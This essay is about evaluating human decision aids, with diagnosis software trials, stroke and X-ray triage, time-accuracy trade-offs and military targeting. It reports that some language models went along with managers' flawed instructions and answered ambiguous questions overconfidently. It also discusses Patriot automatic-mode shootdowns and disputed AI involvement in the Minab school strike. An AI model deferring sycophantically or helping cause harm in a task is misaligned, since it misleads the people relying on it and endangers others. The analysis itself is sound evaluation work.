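Engelmann and Gettys (1983), in *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation*, asked twelve psychology graduate students, as experts on the problem, how their department could keep attracting talented and motivated graduate students. The students had unlimited time. When they ran out of ideas, the experimenter asked them to go on, and afterwards they kept a log of further ideas for at least a week. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 180 different actions. The average student had thought of 26 of them, about one in seven. One student thought of 11 and another 63.

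A decision aid that supplied the missing 154 actions would have given the average student seven times as many options. The students also rated the actions, and the highest-rated was to give graduate students more money, though the students were hardly neutral on this question. Ten of the twelve had already thought of it, so a complete list would have given those ten many more ideas but none rated higher than the best they already had.

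Undergraduates in earlier experiments did worse than these students. They worked on a different problem and named 12 actions on average, and paying them for good performance didn't help. Engelmann and Gettys also cite research in which car mechanics, asked for possible explanations of a problem, produced lists nearly as incomplete as those of non-experts. In a second experiment, the graduate students beat undergraduates on a problem where their special knowledge didn't help. The graduate students also scored about twice as high on a test of divergent thinking, which measures how many uses a person can find for an ordinary object. Engelmann and Gettys therefore left open whether expertise itself helps people think of options.

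These findings conflict less with Klein's than they seem to. His fire commanders needed one workable action for a type of situation they had met many times. The students faced an open question with many partial answers, several of which the department could adopt together. An aid that lists options can help most when the problem is unfamiliar or has many possible solutions, and least when an experienced person recognizes the problem immediately.

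### Lists of possible diagnoses

Medicine has the closest real test of option-generating software. Doctors make a differential diagnosis, a list of diseases that could explain the patient's symptoms, and since the 1960s programmers have written software that produces such lists. Because most test cases have a known answer, researchers can check whether the right diagnosis is on the list and whether the doctor chooses it.

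*The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators* (Riches, Panagioti and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 36 articles on 11 such programs. On average, the programs listed the right diagnosis 70% of the time, though results varied greatly between studies. Many researchers had called this figure "diagnostic accuracy", but Riches and colleagues renamed it "accurate diagnosis retrieval" because the lists varied in length and the right answer could be anywhere on them. The new name is sensible, since a program could reach 100% by listing every known disease. The programs did no better than clinicians at naming the right diagnosis, but clinicians who consulted one and then revised their own lists improved slightly. The reviewers were concerned that long lists with many irrelevant entries could leave a doctor less certain than before.

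#### Longer lists, slightly better lists

Ramnarayan, Roberts and colleagues (2006), in *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system*, measured both the useful and the useless additions people made to their answers after seeing a program's suggestions. They tested Isabel, which takes a short description of a sick child and suggests ten diagnoses. One of the researchers worked for the company that makes it. Doctors and medical students read case descriptions based on real emergency patients, wrote down their diagnoses, tests and treatments, and then saw Isabel's suggestions and could revise their answers. Participants could not reread the case, which made it less likely that any improvement came from a second look. Two senior pediatricians had decided which diagnoses a safe assessment had to include, about two per case.

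After seeing Isabel's suggestions, participants listed 5.7 diagnoses per case instead of 3.9, and the number of irrelevant ones doubled from 0.7 to 1.4. Over twelve cases, the average participant omitted at least one essential diagnosis in 5.5 cases before using Isabel and in 5.0 afterwards. The pediatricians considered only about one in ten of the added diagnoses important.

The researchers also scored each list from 0 to 1, giving full marks only to lists with all the important diagnoses and no others. The average score rose from 0.38 to 0.43, but scores fell for 9 of the 52 people who finished all their cases, as their lists got longer. Counting diagnoses would have recorded these longer lists as an improvement, because a count doesn't penalize padding.

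The benefit shrank further as participants moved from the list of diagnoses to the treatment plan. After seeing Isabel's suggestions, they added 86 important tests but removed 64 important ones they had already planned. Their test plan score rose only from 0.345 to 0.364, and their treatment plan score by 0.01. However, the longer lists did not lead to many unnecessary tests, and reading the suggestions took a median of one minute. Doctors in an earlier experiment with two older programs needed about 22 extra minutes.

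#### From the list to the diagnosis

A doctor must pick the right disease from the list before treating the patient for it. Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014) scored that final choice in *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*. They gave 297 British family doctors (GPs) nine computer-simulated patients with chest pain, abdominal pain or breathlessness. A more common illness could explain some of each patient's symptoms, as irritable bowel syndrome could for a woman with ovarian cancer. The doctors asked questions and then named the most likely diagnosis.

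One group of doctors worked without help and diagnosed 63% of cases correctly. A second group saw a list of possible diagnoses before asking any questions, and was right in 69%. A third group saw a list only after naming a diagnosis. The list showed the diseases that their questions had not yet ruled out, and they could then ask more questions or change their answer. This group was right in 65%, too close to 63% to count as a difference.

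The lists in the early group had 17 diagnoses on average and always included the right one, so they would have scored 100% by the measure Riches and colleagues used. The doctors had to keep each list on screen for at least 20 seconds and confirm that they had read it. They still chose wrongly in 31% of cases, compared with 37% for doctors without a list, so the lists prevented about one mistake in six.

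The size of the improvement is also uncertain. Kostopoulou and colleagues estimate that one extra patient in 17 would get the right diagnosis, but their data are consistent with anything from one in 9 to one in 146. They detected no increase in the time taken or the number of questions asked.

Kostopoulou and colleagues later built a prototype that shows an early list inside the software GPs use for patient records. Thirty-four GPs each saw 12 patients played by actors, six without the prototype and, on a later day, six with it. They diagnosed correctly in 49.5% of consultations without it and 58% with it, and the consultations were not noticeably longer. This is encouraging because talking to an actor is much closer to ordinary practice than reading a case on a screen. However, the gain may not come entirely from the list. The prototype also led doctors to record about 12 findings per patient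 during the consultation instead of fewer than two, and they always used it in the second session, after they had had some practice.

#### Early or late

If lists help, evaluators also need to know when the software should show them. Sibbald, Monteiro and colleagues (2021), in *Should electronic differential diagnosis support be used early or late*, gave 16 written cases to 190 Canadian medical students, residents and practicing physicians. Half the cases were the easiest and half the hardest from an older study. Everyone first listed diagnoses from the patient's age, sex and main complaint. The early group then used Isabel, the diagnostic software, before reading the rest of the case, and the late group used it afterwards.

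| Stage | Early group | Late group |
|---|---|---|
| Main complaint only | 5.6 diagnoses, right one included in 12% of cases | 5.1 diagnoses, 11% |
| Second list | After Isabel: 8.0 diagnoses, 19% | After the full case: 5.3 diagnoses, 21% |
| Final list | After the full case: 7.1 diagnoses, 25% | After Isabel: 6.2 diagnoses, 30% |

Using Isabel early added 2.3 diagnoses to the list and using it late added 0.9, so early use was more than twice as effective when measured by the number of options. But the late group's final lists were shorter and more often included the right diagnosis. Isabel raised the share of lists with the right diagnosis by 7 percentage points when people used it early and by 9 when they used it late (the paper's summary gives 8).

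Sibbald and colleagues acknowledge that no group looked at the case again without Isabel, so some of the late group's 9-point gain may come from the second look. The early group can be compared with the late group, which wrote its second list after reading the full case but before using Isabel. Those second lists included the right diagnosis in 21% of cases, against 25% for the early group's final lists. The benefit of early use is therefore about 4 points, rather than the 7 points in the before-and-after comparison.

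The Canadian and British experiments scored different things, which may explain why the Canadian results seem to contradict those of the British GPs, who gained from an early list but not from a late one. The Canadians could add a disease to their list without penalty, and got credit for a correct one wherever it ranked. Sibbald and colleagues also tried a score that took account of rank, and reached the same conclusions. The GPs in the late group had already committed to one diagnosis and would have had to abandon it. It seems likely that late suggestions add options to a list more readily than they change a mind. A military staff that has already briefed its commander on a plan is more like the GPs in the late group.

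In both experiments with Isabel, the least experienced people gained most. When used late, Isabel added 13 points for students in Canada and 5 for practicing physicians. This fits Klein's view that comparing options may help novices, and it suggests that a tool's benefit to trainees may not predict its benefit to experts.

#### Better software, same choice

*Cracking the code* also compared Isabel's suggestions with those of specialists from several fields who met to discuss patients with suspected rare diseases. The program could help, but its suggestions differed from the specialists', and it depended on clinicians to filter its input.

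Language models can now write such lists from a much fuller description of the patient than Isabel takes, and may well include the right diagnosis far more often than the 70% in the review. Kostopoulou's early group suggests how much that improvement alone might help, since those doctors had lists that included the right diagnosis in every case, and their accuracy rose by 6 points. To do much better, software would have to help doctors choose from the list, for example by putting the likeliest diagnosis first or pointing out which question would separate two candidates. The GPs in that experiment got neither kind of help, and the researchers deliberately put the diagnoses in random order.

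### What to report instead of a count

For each problem, an evaluator can measure the quality of the best valid option on the list, the number of options the person reviewed, and the quality of the option they chose, instead of counting the options listed. The evaluator should take all three measurements for people working with the aid and for similar people working without it.

To find the best valid option, the evaluator can again use Engelmann and Gettys's method, which is to pool every option that any person or tool produced for the problem, merge the duplicates and have judges rate what remains. The pool will still miss some good options, so the best possible option may be better than any in it. Ideally, the judges would not have proposed any of the options themselves, unlike the graduate students, who did both.

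Counting the options people reviewed requires records of what they opened and for how long, because a tool may display far more than anyone reads. In one trial, junior doctors treating children had the decision aid Isabel available but looked at its advice only about 2% of the time, so the length of its lists can hardly have affected the other 98% of their patients.

It also helps to record where the chosen option came from and how high the software ranked it. If people nearly always take the top option, the result depends mainly on the software's ranking. If they usually keep their own idea, the aid may only be confirming it.

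Together the measurements can locate a problem, as in these invented results on a 100-point scale:

| Measure | Without the aid | With aid A | With aid B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options on the list | 3 | 300 | 3 |
| Options reviewed | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Best valid option on the list | 70 | 85 | 70 |
| Option chosen | 64 | 65 | 69 |

Aid A found a much better option than people did, but that option reached almost nobody, probably because the ranking was poor or the display hid it. Aid B, which might be a table of the fuel, timing and risk of the crew's own three plans, added no options but improved the choice by five points. A count of options would have favored aid A, 300 to 3.

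## When faster decisions and more problems handled count as improvement

An aid that leaves people's choices unchanged can still help if they reach them sooner, since a good decision can come too late to be useful. But a claim that an aid is "faster" means little until we know what period the evaluator measured and how much harm a minute's delay does.

### Which time was measured

Suppose a crew without an aid takes 10 minutes to handle a problem: 4 to understand it, 5 to work out a plan, and 1 to decide and give the order. New software produces a plan in 10 seconds, 30 times as fast as the crew. The crew then needs 3 minutes to check that plan against the fuel, the weather and the commander's instructions. The total time falls from 10 minutes to 8 minutes 10 seconds, a cut of 18%. If one plan in ten fails the check and the crew has to plan by hand, the average rises to 8 minutes 40 seconds.

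A vendor could truthfully advertise this software as 30 times faster. Making it instant would save the crew only another 10 seconds, because people take up nearly all the remaining time. Shortening the check, for example by showing the fuel and weather next to each plan, would help far more.

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, timed the pilots rather than the software in the airline diversion experiment described earlier. Thirty-two professional pilots, eight for each version of the aid, handled three emergencies in a flight simulator. Timing started when a pilot called up the aid or switched it to emergency mode, and stopped when the pilot announced an airport.

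After an engine failure, pilots with recommendations decided about 85 seconds sooner than pilots with a plain table of airports. When a passenger had a heart attack over the sea, the recommendations saved no time, because pilots with the plain table mostly glanced at the few nearest airports and chose one, which took about as long as verifying a recommendation. Pilots who had both the recommendations and a table of highlighted hazards decided 82 seconds sooner than those with recommendations alone, since many had used the table during normal flight and already had an airport in mind. In the third emergency, the destination airport closed an hour before landing. Nobody was in a hurry, and all four groups took about the same time, but six of the eight pilots with recommendations chose an airport that was filling up with other diverted flights, compared with one of the eight with the plain table.

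With eight pilots in each group, these differences are rough estimates. Before the clock started, pilots who studied the table in normal flight had already done some of their thinking, and everyone had spent several minutes securing the failed engine. End-to-end decision time, which starts when the problem appears, would have included those minutes.

### What a minute costs

People can usually decide faster if they accept more mistakes, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. A crew that guesses will therefore score better than one that thinks if only time is measured. To compare them fairly, an evaluator needs to put time and accuracy on a single scale, which means deciding how much extra accuracy would justify a given delay.

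Suppose a correct action is worth 100 points if the crew takes it at once and loses c points for every minute of delay. A wrong action is worth nothing. The average score is then

accuracy × (100 − c × minutes)

With an aid, the crew takes 2 minutes instead of 16, but is right 75% of the time instead of 90%.

| Points lost per minute (c) | 90% correct at 16 minutes | 75% correct at 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|
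| 0 | 90.0 | 75.0 |
| 1 | 75.6 | 73.5 |
| 2 | 61.2 | 72.0 |
| 5 | 18.0 | 67.5 |

The aided crew is eight times as fast in every row, but it does better only if each minute of delay lowers the score by more than about 1.16 points. The Air Force hasn't published how much harm delay does in its scenarios, so outsiders can't tell whether its seven-fold cut in decision time made up for any loss of accuracy that came with it.

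The result also depends on how much harm a wrong action does. If a wrong action loses 100 points instead of scoring zero, the slow crew scores higher, 51.2 to 47.0, even when each minute of delay loses 2 points, because the fast crew makes two and a half times as many mistakes. The fast crew then scores higher only if each minute of delay loses more than about 2.3 points.

The harm from a real delay rarely grows by the same amount each minute. An aircraft low on fuel may be able to wait ten minutes safely but crash if it waits twenty. If the action in the example were useless after 15 minutes, the slow crew would score zero. If waiting made no difference for an hour, the slow crew would win by 15 points. Because the penalty for delay can decide which crew wins, the evaluator has to agree on it with people who know the task before anyone sees the results.

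### Stroke care, where the price is known

Stroke is one of the few fields in which researchers have estimated how much delay harms patients. When a clot blocks a large artery in the brain, doctors can remove it through a tube, an operation called thrombectomy. *A Bayesian conditional probability simulation framework for pre-hospital stroke transport decisions* cites an analysis of 390 patients in whom doctors had largely restored blood flow. Each hour of delay lowered the odds of a better outcome by 16%. The operation's benefit remained statistically detectable until 7 hours 18 minutes after the first symptoms.

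*Quality of life and cost consequence of delays in endovascular treatment* measures the loss in quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in poor health as less than a full year. In its model of patients in China, an hour's delay reduces healthy life by 0.45 of these years, or about 165 days, which is nearly three days per minute. This is a model average, and the loss per minute may not be the same everywhere. *Treatment time metrics and functional outcomes after endovascular thrombectomy* divides the delay into the time before the patient reaches hospital, the time from arrival to the start of the operation, and the time from then until blood flows again. How much each affects recovery is not fully understood.

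*Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of software that shortens the middle interval. The software checks the brain scan for a blocked artery and alerts the stroke team through a phone app, where the team can also view the images and exchange messages. Four hospitals around Houston switched it on one after another, in a largely random order, between 2021 and 2022. The trial covered 243 patients who had the operation.

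The median time from arrival to the start of the operation fell from 100 minutes before the software to 88 after. After adjusting for differences between hospitals and patients, the researchers estimated a saving of 11.2 minutes, with a plausible range of 4 to 18. The preliminary studies cited earlier had suggested a much larger saving, 38 minutes between scan and intervention, but they could not easily separate the software's effect from other improvements hospitals were making at the same time. The Houston design dealt with this better, and treatment times there were not already falling before the software arrived.

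The software took less than five minutes, including sending the images, so people spent most of the remaining 88 minutes preparing the patient, the room and the team. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues think the shared messages may have helped different teams work in parallel, and that staff may have moved faster because colleagues could see what they were doing. The trial tested the alerts and the messaging together, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the AI.

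If the Chinese estimate of 165 days of healthy life per hour saved holds in Texas, saving 11 minutes would give each patient about a month of healthy life on average. That is a substantial benefit, but a trial of this size could hardly detect it in patients' recovery, since saving 11 minutes raises the odds of a better outcome by only about 3%. Three months later, 42% of patients treated with the software could live independently, compared with 32% of those treated before its introduction, but chance could easily produce that difference.

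Deaths fell from 31% to 13%, a drop that would rarely happen by chance. But 11 minutes is too short to explain so large a drop, and the researchers say the reason isn't clear. Fewer patients in the later group had a blockage in the internal carotid artery, which predicts death, and fewer had a serious bleed, so the software shouldn't get credit for the whole difference. The trial also included only patients who had the operation, so it can't show how many false alarms the teams dealt with or whether the alerts changed who was treated.

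### Time saved in the wrong place

*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, LungIMPACT. It covered 93,326 chest X-rays that family doctors had requested at five English hospital groups. Software marked possible abnormalities on all of them. On randomly selected days, it also flagged suspicious X-rays so that staff could report on them first. The trial therefore tested the effect of reordering the queue, not of using the AI.

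| Median time from X-ray to | Usual order | AI priority |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 47 hours | 34.1 hours |
| Urgent cancer referral | 15 days | 14 days |
| CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| Start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the report came reliably sooner. The stage at which doctors found the cancers didn't differ either. (The time to a CT scan is longer than the time to diagnosis because many patients had a scan for some unrelated reason. For scans within two weeks of the X-ray, the median was 8 days in both groups.)

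An evaluation that measured only the time to the report would have shown a 27% cut. But the 13 hours saved are only about 1% of the 46 days to diagnosis, and they help only if somebody is ready to act on the report. Woznitza and colleagues suspect that hospitals had too little capacity to report immediately and to arrange the next tests.

An earlier trial by members of the same team supports this explanation. In *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (2022), radiographers read the X-ray immediately, and patients could go straight to a CT scan. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32 without any AI, because the trial removed the wait between steps. The trial included only 49 cancers, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

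The LungIMPACT data also suggest that some patients lost more time because of how their X-ray was read than because it waited in a queue. Of the 558 people with lung cancer, 53 had an X-ray that the software marked as abnormal but the human report called normal. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days when both found something abnormal. Some of these cancers were probably harder to see, and the researchers knew of only a few cases in which the person reporting had definitely made an error. Still, the 68-day gap is far larger than any gain from reordering the queue, so better readings might speed up diagnosis more than faster ones.

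### When better decisions take longer

An aid can improve decisions while slowing them down. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh and colleagues (2025) gave 92 American doctors an hour to work through five written cases based on real patients. As new information arrived, the doctors had to decide what to do next, such as which test to order or how to treat the patient. Half could use GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, alongside their usual references, while the rest had only the references.

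Specialists had written a scoring guide for each case. The doctors with GPT-4 averaged 43.0 points out of 100 and those without it averaged 35.7, a difference of 6.5 after statistical adjustment. The GPT-4 group took about two minutes longer per case, roughly 13 minutes instead of 11, and finished 178 cases instead of 197, so the aid failed on both speed and throughput. Yet the group earned about 9% more points in total, because its higher scores outweighed the 10% fall in the number of cases.

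The extra time alone doesn't seem to explain the improvement. Each additional minute on a case was associated with a score only 0.6 points higher, and the doctors with GPT-4 still led by 5.4 points after the researchers adjusted for time. Part of the lead may reflect longer answers, since it shrank to 3.7 points after they adjusted for length. The scoring guide gave credit for good suggestions but didn't deduct points for bad ones, which favors anyone who writes more. Separate ratings of possible harm differed little between the groups.

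The aid gained 6.5 points but took about two minutes longer, so it was worthwhile unless each minute of delay was worse than losing about 3.3 points. A two-minute delay does almost no harm for most decisions on a hospital ward, but it could be fatal for a patient whose heart has stopped.

### How throughput can rise

Throughput can also rise when nobody is deciding better or faster. Suppose a crew needs 2 minutes for an easy problem and 10 for a hard one. If half the problems it handles are easy, it handles 10 in an hour. If nine out of ten are easy, it handles about 21. An aid that sorts problems by difficulty could cause this if the crew worked through the easy ones and left the hard ones waiting. An evaluator can guard against this by reporting easy and hard problems separately, along with the number still open at the end.

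People can also handle problems faster by thinking less about each one. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan describe the Patriot air defense system in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*. In its automatic mode, the system fires unless the operator objects within about 15 seconds, which they consider too short to rule out a false target or establish whether an aircraft is friendly. In 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, both of which would have been included in a count of targets engaged. Investigators believed that problems with the automatic mode were responsible.

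In that mode the software does nearly all the work, and the operator has only a brief chance to stop it. An evaluator who attributes every engagement to a "human-machine team" hides how little the human did. A separate count of the problems in which a person opened, changed or rejected the aid's output is more informative. Removing people altogether can greatly raise throughput, and a lenient score may not show any loss in quality. GPT-4 alone averaged 43.7 points on the cases from Goh and colleagues, about the same as the doctors who used it, but the scale never penalized wrong answers.

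One person can supervise only so much at once. Cummings and colleagues describe an experiment in which operators controlled 8, 12 or 16 Tomahawk missiles in flight. Performance fell significantly at 16, whether new targets appeared every four minutes or every two. Studies of air traffic control found a similar limit of about 16 aircraft. The exact number may not carry over to other tasks, but a team that copes well with 8 problems at once may do badly with 16. Evaluators should therefore test at the workload they expect in use.

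Even a real rise in throughput has to be weighed against the harm from mistakes. Suppose a crew handles 6 problems an hour and gets 90% right without an aid, but handles 20 and gets 75% right with one. The aid raises correct actions from 5.4 to 15 an hour and wrong ones from 0.6 to 5. If a wrong action does as much harm as a correct one does good, the crew does much better with the aid, with a net benefit of 10 an hour instead of 4.8. If a wrong action does three times as much harm, the net benefit with the aid is zero, and the crew does better without it. The two are equal when a wrong action does about 2.2 times as much harm as a correct one does good.

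### What happens to the time saved

David Woods and Erik Hollnagel, who study how people and machines work together, describe a "law of stretched systems". Under this law, organizations run close to capacity, so when new technology creates some slack, they use it to do more work at a faster pace. This casts doubt on the common argument that decision aids free people to think.

Suppose that in a trial, an aid cuts the time to prepare a target file from 60 minutes to 20, and analysts spend 10 of the 40 minutes saved on a second check. Errors fall, and the trial is a success. Once the software is in service, the unit gives each analyst three times as many files, which leaves no time for the second check. The trial measured the aid accurately, but only at the earlier workload.

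The law is a generalization from many workplaces and doesn't predict how much of the saved time will disappear. Some aids save no time, as the doctors who used GPT-4 found. But the law gives evaluators a good reason to run part of a trial at the workload managers would set once they had the software, and to ask in advance who will decide how the saved time is used.

### A thousand targets in a day

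The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026 shows that a count of targets is an incomplete measure of improvement. The US military plans strikes with the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps choose targets and weapons. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before it. This fits the law of stretched systems, since the military used the faster planning to strike more targets.

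A thousand targets a day is about one every 86 seconds. Each target could have received more than 86 seconds of attention, because many people worked in parallel and could have prepared some targets long before the war. Without knowing how many people reviewed targets, and for how long, nobody can tell whether each one got more or less scrutiny than before.

The count also doesn't include an error rate, and if that rate stayed the same, ten times as many targets would mean ten times as many mistakes. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. Those figures can't supply the missing rate, because they predate the war and cover only object recognition in images, which is one part of choosing a target. In Mitchell (2026), *Where AI is — and isn't — accelerating military missions today*, an Army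 intelligence adviser praises AI for making target recognition much faster but gives no accuracy figure. The adviser also says that automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today".

Comparing strikes planned with and without AI would be hard even for the military. In Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a US military spokesperson says the military has "no way of knowing" whether specific strikes used AI.

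On the first day of the war, US missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed about 120 children. Press accounts broadly agree that the military's information was out of date. The site had once been part of a naval base, and the military had not updated its record after the change (Chennamkulath 2026, *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*). An analyst had noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a tool that was not linked to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on the Los Angeles Times.

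The accounts differ on whether AI shares the blame. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation that cites officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, who list flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI as causes. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people. On that account, reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared old and new satellite images, and it is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison.

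Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Reports also differ on what Claude, Anthropic's language model, did while working with Maven at the time. The Decoder states that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times (2026) reports that it does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike, The Next Web reported. Members of Congress demanded the Pentagon's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had still not released them by November 26, according to Newsweek.

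The two explanations call for different tests. If the fault lay in the records, the software may have worked as designed and brought a wrong target forward sooner, and a trial with accurate records would never reveal this. If people relied on the software instead of checking, they may have saved time by cutting short the review that could have caught the mistake. The count of targets would not show the mistake, because it includes strikes on wrong buildings as well as right ones. To tell the two explanations apart, an investigator would need to know, for each target, how old the images were, how long people spent reviewing it and whether a later check confirmed it.

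## Scoring the decision that was taken

To find out whether an aid leads to better actions, an evaluator has to score the actions. The right method depends on what the evaluator can learn afterwards. A biopsy may confirm that a patient had cancer, but nothing will show which of five sound battle plans was the right one. Sometimes the decision prevents anyone from seeing the relevant outcome, as when a judge keeps someone in jail and never learns how they would have behaved if released.

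### When the right answer comes to light

Suppose people decide, for each of 100 cases, whether to act, and it later turns out that 40 of the cases needed action. Acting on one of those 40 is a hit (or true positive), and leaving it alone is a miss. Acting on one of the other 60 is a false alarm (or false positive). These are invented results with and without an aid:

| | Without the aid | With the aid |
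|---|---|---|
| Hits | 30 | 34 |
| Misses | 10 | 6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 18 |
| Correctly left alone | 54 | 42 |
| Accuracy | 84% | 76% |

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right, and it falls by eight points with the aid. But it gives misses and false alarms equal weight, and they are rarely equally bad. The aid prevented 4 misses and caused 12 extra false alarms, which is probably a good trade if the action is an extra scan for a possible stroke, but a terrible one if it is firing a missile at an aircraft.

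Medical statisticians use a measure called net benefit, which takes this difference into account:

net benefit = (hits ÷ cases) − w × (false alarms ÷ cases)

The weight w is the harm done by one unnecessary action divided by the good done by one necessary action. With a weight of 1/4, four false alarms cancel out one hit. The net benefit is then 0.30 − 0.06/4 = 0.285 without the aid and 0.34 − 0.18/4 = 0.295 with it, so the aid adds the equivalent of one hit per 100 cases. With a weight of 1, the aid lowers net benefit from 0.24 to 0.16. Net benefit is the same with and without the aid at a weight of 1/3, because the aid causes three extra false alarms for each extra hit.

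People who find it hard to name a weight can often say how likely a problem must be before they would act. Someone who would act at a 20% chance accepts four false alarms for each hit, which means a weight of 1/4. Someone who would act only at 50% has a weight of 1.

Acting on every case requires no aid, so its net benefit is a useful baseline. Here, this policy produces 40 hits and 60 false alarms. At a weight of 1/4 its net benefit is 0.25, less than either team's, but below a weight of 1/7 it beats both teams.

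As with the penalty for delay, the evaluator has to fix the weight in advance. Otherwise a vendor could choose 1/4 and a critic could choose 1, both with correct arithmetic. Ideally, the people who bear the consequences should have a say in the weight. Publishing the four counts as well lets readers who disagree apply their own weight.

The right answer must also come from a source that the aid can't influence. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of software that suggests diagnoses to radiologists, with the diagnosis recorded at discharge as the true one. The method assumes that the software's suggestion has no effect on that record. But a doctor who has seen the suggestion might repeat it in the discharge diagnosis, and the suggestion would then count as correct even if it was wrong.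 Using a biopsy result or the diagnosis of a reviewer who hasn't seen the software's output avoids this problem.

Recording the right answer for every case also helps when the software changes, because repeating a trial for each update is usually impractical. The method in *Bounding the Causal Impact* instead runs the new version on the old trial's cases, checks where it would have been right, and calculates a range for its effect on patients. The method assumes that a correct suggestion never leaves a patient worse off than an incorrect one, which could be false if doctors act against the advice. Trial data can disprove this assumption but can't prove it, and so far the method has been demonstrated only in a simulation.

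### When several answers are reasonable

When several plans could work, later events will not show which was correct, so evaluators usually ask experts to rate them. The experts should not know whether the people who made a plan had the aid. They also should not know how the plan turned out, because of outcome bias.

It is hard to hide from raters which crews used an aid. Plans written with software tend to have uniform headings and full sentences, while a crew working alone may leave abbreviations and arrows on a whiteboard. Raters may then score the tidy plans higher or lower depending on their opinion of software. Someone outside the study can copy every plan into one template, though they may correct mistakes or lose details. To check whether this hid the aid, the evaluator can ask raters at the end to guess which plans came from aided crews. If half the plans did and the raters are right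 about half the time, the aid was hidden. If they are right 80% of the time, their scores may reflect their opinion of software, or they may have guessed well because the aided plans were better.

#### Whether raters agree

Suppose two raters sort 100 plans into acceptable and unacceptable, and each accepts 80. They give the same verdict on 80 of the plans. If each had accepted 80 plans at random, they would have agreed on about 68 (64 that both accept and 4 that both reject). They agreed on 12 more plans than expected by chance, out of a possible 32. This ratio, 0.375, is called Cohen's kappa. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

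Averaging more raters' scores gives a more reliable result. If any two raters' scores correlate 0.4, the average of five raters would correlate about 0.77 with the average of another five. But raters can agree and still be wrong. Officers who trained at the same school may all favor the same outdated tactic and mark down an unfamiliar plan that would have worked. This shared bias is a particular problem when evaluating aids meant to find options people miss.

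Raters also disagree when the problem is unclear. Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, give the example of an instruction to reuse a strategy from "the economic crisis", which could mean 2008 or 2020. They tested four language models on 30 business scenarios. When people cleared up the ambiguities first, the models gave better advice and improved most at keeping to the stated constraints. A panel would probably also benefit from clearing up ambiguities before scoring, so that all raters interpret the question the same way.

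The researchers also gave the models flawed instructions from managers, which some models challenged and others followed. Evaluators who include such problems need to decide in advance how to score a refusal. Otherwise, a crew that correctly rejects a bad order could get no marks because it produced no plan.

#### Software as the judge

Ozturk Birim and colleagues used software to score the advice for agreement, actionability, quality of justification and adherence to constraints, after checking its scores against human ones. This makes it easy to score thousands of decisions. But the software may reward good writing, because language models can produce a fluent justification for a poor choice. The researchers also warn that the models often answer ambiguous questions confidently instead of pointing out the ambiguity. Adherence to constraints is probably the safest of the four scores, because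 whether a plan exceeds the budget is a matter of fact. The study scored the models' advice, not managers' decisions, so it can't show whether managers who received that advice decided better.

#### Lists of critical errors

Experts can agree in advance on a list of critical errors, any of which makes a plan fail, instead of rating the whole plan. For a strike plan, these might include a route too long for the aircraft's fuel or a weapon whose guidance won't work through the forecast cloud. For a prescription, one would be a drug the patient is allergic to. Raters usually find it easier to agree on whether a plan contains a listed error than on how good the plan is, and the list also catches critical errors that an average score would hide.

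A list of critical errors can include only those that people anticipated, and software may make mistakes that no person would. The list also favors timid plans unless it includes failures to act, because a crew that does nothing will never run out of fuel. Critical errors are also rare, so an evaluator needs about 1,100 decisions with the aid and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 4% of decisions to 2%.

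#### Distance from the best available option

Raw scores are hard to compare between problems, because a choice worth 60 points is excellent if the best option was worth 62 and poor if it was worth 95. The evaluator can instead subtract the score of the chosen option from the score of the best available option.

The result depends on which options count as available. Suppose an aided crew lists an option worth 85 points and chooses one worth 75, while an unaided crew's best option is worth 70 and it chooses one worth 68. The aided crew fell 10 points short of the best option on its own list and the unaided crew fell 2 short, so the aid seems to have done harm. But compared with the best option on either list, the aided crew fell 10 short and the unaided crew 17. The evaluator should therefore compare both crews with the pool of everyone's options described earlier. The experts should rate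 each option on what the crew could have known at the time.

#### Replaying the plan in a simulation

A simulator can run the same plan hundreds of times with different random events, which measures the plan's quality much better than a single run. Suppose one plan succeeds 70% of the time and another 60%. If the evaluator runs each once, there is an 18% chance that the better plan fails and the worse one succeeds, and a 54% chance that both succeed or both fail. With 500 runs of each, the better plan almost always succeeds more often.

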